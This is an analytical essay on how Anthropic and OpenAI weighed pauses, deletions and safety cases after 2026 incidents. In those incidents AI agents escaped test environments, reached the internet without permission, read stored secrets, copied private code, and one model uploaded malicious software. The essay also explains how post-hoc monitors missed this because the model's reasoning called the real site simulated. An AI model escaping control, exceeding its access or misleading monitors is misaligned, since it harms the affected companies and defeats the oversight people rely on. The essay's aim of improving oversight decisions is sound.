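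*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. That claim depends on the safeguards being followed, just as the response team's estimate depended on the data-centre operator's cooperation. Anthropic's own post said that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which is a reason to ask whether the condition would be met. Anthropic and OpenAI may have disagreed about the danger, or they may have had different models and thresholds. Outsiders cannot tell which, because neither company gave a number for its risk or its threshold.

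Anthropic later corrected part of its first account, which had described the July incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were simulated. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless. Anthropic had also missed a fourth incident, from January, because its first search of about 141,000 records had left some out.

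A second search, of about 481 million records, found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search.

Anthropic also tested its new defences against the old incidents. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, in which a model called Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site. They wrongly classified the site as simulated on the basis of the model's reasoning. In a simulation of this incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after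 correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave in a real one. Astra's perfect score also came from a simulated environment, so it is subject to the same doubt.

### Decisions without stated odds

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason or condition given |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI lets the test continue | Stopping it was "not required" |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts cyber tests | Two days of repairs came first |
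| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | New requirements are in place |
| 31 August | Anthropic keeps some training environments paused | A review or an updated monitor is still to come |
| 1 September | OpenAI plans to release Astra soon | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

Neither company published a chance of success for any of these decisions, though staff may have discussed one privately. As with the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance", readers have to guess how much risk the companies' wording allows.

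On 7 July, it would have been fairly easy to define a chance of success for the restart, such as the chance that no agent would reach the internet without permission in the following week. Whoever estimated it would have had to consider routes to the internet that were still open. The restart failed within a day, but OpenAI did not begin responding until the alert of 19 July, so the company would also have needed a reliable way to check the result.

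OpenAI's practice of reviewing each workload separately offers a way to check how accurate such estimates are. If its staff had recorded a 98 per cent chance of a safe restart for each of 50 workloads, they should have expected about one failure. Five failures would have been strong evidence of overconfidence, and the company could have corrected for it before restarting anything more dangerous.

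### Why a pause needs less certainty than a deletion

Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, the most serious alerts go immediately to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even without proof that the agent is dangerous.

The rule doctors use for treatment shows why this makes sense. Suppose that stopping a real attack saves 90 points and that a needless pause loses 1. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above about 1 per cent. By that standard, the staff on call on 27 June should have stopped the test, because they had already confirmed that the agents were doing something nobody had authorised. On 19 July, a pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come about two hours before agents read the stored secrets, but the responders may have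 needed part of that time to find out which test to stop. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt tests quickly.

Deleting a harmless model does much more harm than pausing one. If deleting a harmless model loses 60 points and deleting a dangerous one saves 90, the company should delete a model only if it is more than 40 per cent sure that the model is dangerous. That threshold is too low if the company can pause the model instead, because deletion then prevents only the harm that a locked-up copy might do later, for example if somebody stole it. If preventing that harm is worth 5 points, the threshold rises to about 92 per cent.

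OpenAI moved the saved versions of the main model's family into restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. As a result, METR could not question the model that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI can still let investigators use the model later, which deletion would have prevented.

In their accounts of these incidents, neither company reports destroying a model. Anthropic came closest when it discarded three days of training, but it could repeat that training, so it lost time rather than the model. These responses show how the two companies decided on pauses, but they are poor evidence of how certain either would want to be before permanently destroying a model.

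The delay in pausing did permanent harm in July, when agents copied Hugging Face's private code. The company could replace its stolen passwords, but it could not make the code secret again. A pause on 27 June might have prevented that loss, but the much larger pause after 20 July came too late.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. A company could also require one before starting or resuming training, so that those who want to proceed must show why the risk is acceptable.

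A safety case for the restart on 7 July would have needed to support at least three claims: that OpenAI had closed the known route to the internet, that agents could not find another, and that staff would notice an escape and stop it quickly. The repairs were good evidence for the first claim. The second would have been hard to defend after what the agents had done in May and June. The third was also doubtful, because on 27 June staff had noticed unauthorised activity and let it continue. A reviewer could have rejected the restart without calculating any probability, because two of the three claims had so little evidence.

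Companies can collect better evidence for the second claim. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to have a model try to escape from the test environment before the real test, under close supervision and without internet access. If the model fails to escape in hundreds of attempts, the company can cite the result in a safety case. The result would be weaker evidence about a more capable model, or about a large group of agents working together.

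A safety case still needs a threshold, because "acceptably" is as open to interpretation as "sufficiently". It also needs reviewers who are independent of its writers. A company that wants to resume training has a reason to find its own argument convincing, and plausible reasoning can mislead a checker, as it did Anthropic's monitors. METR's next investigation may be a better model for such reviews than its six days at OpenAI. Anthropic has agreed to give METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, and access to records from outside the incident period.

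A safety case can also go out of date. OpenAI warns that security gaps often appear by accident, when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. So an argument that justified a restart on 28 August might no longer hold by the end of September, even if every statement in it was true when the company approved it.
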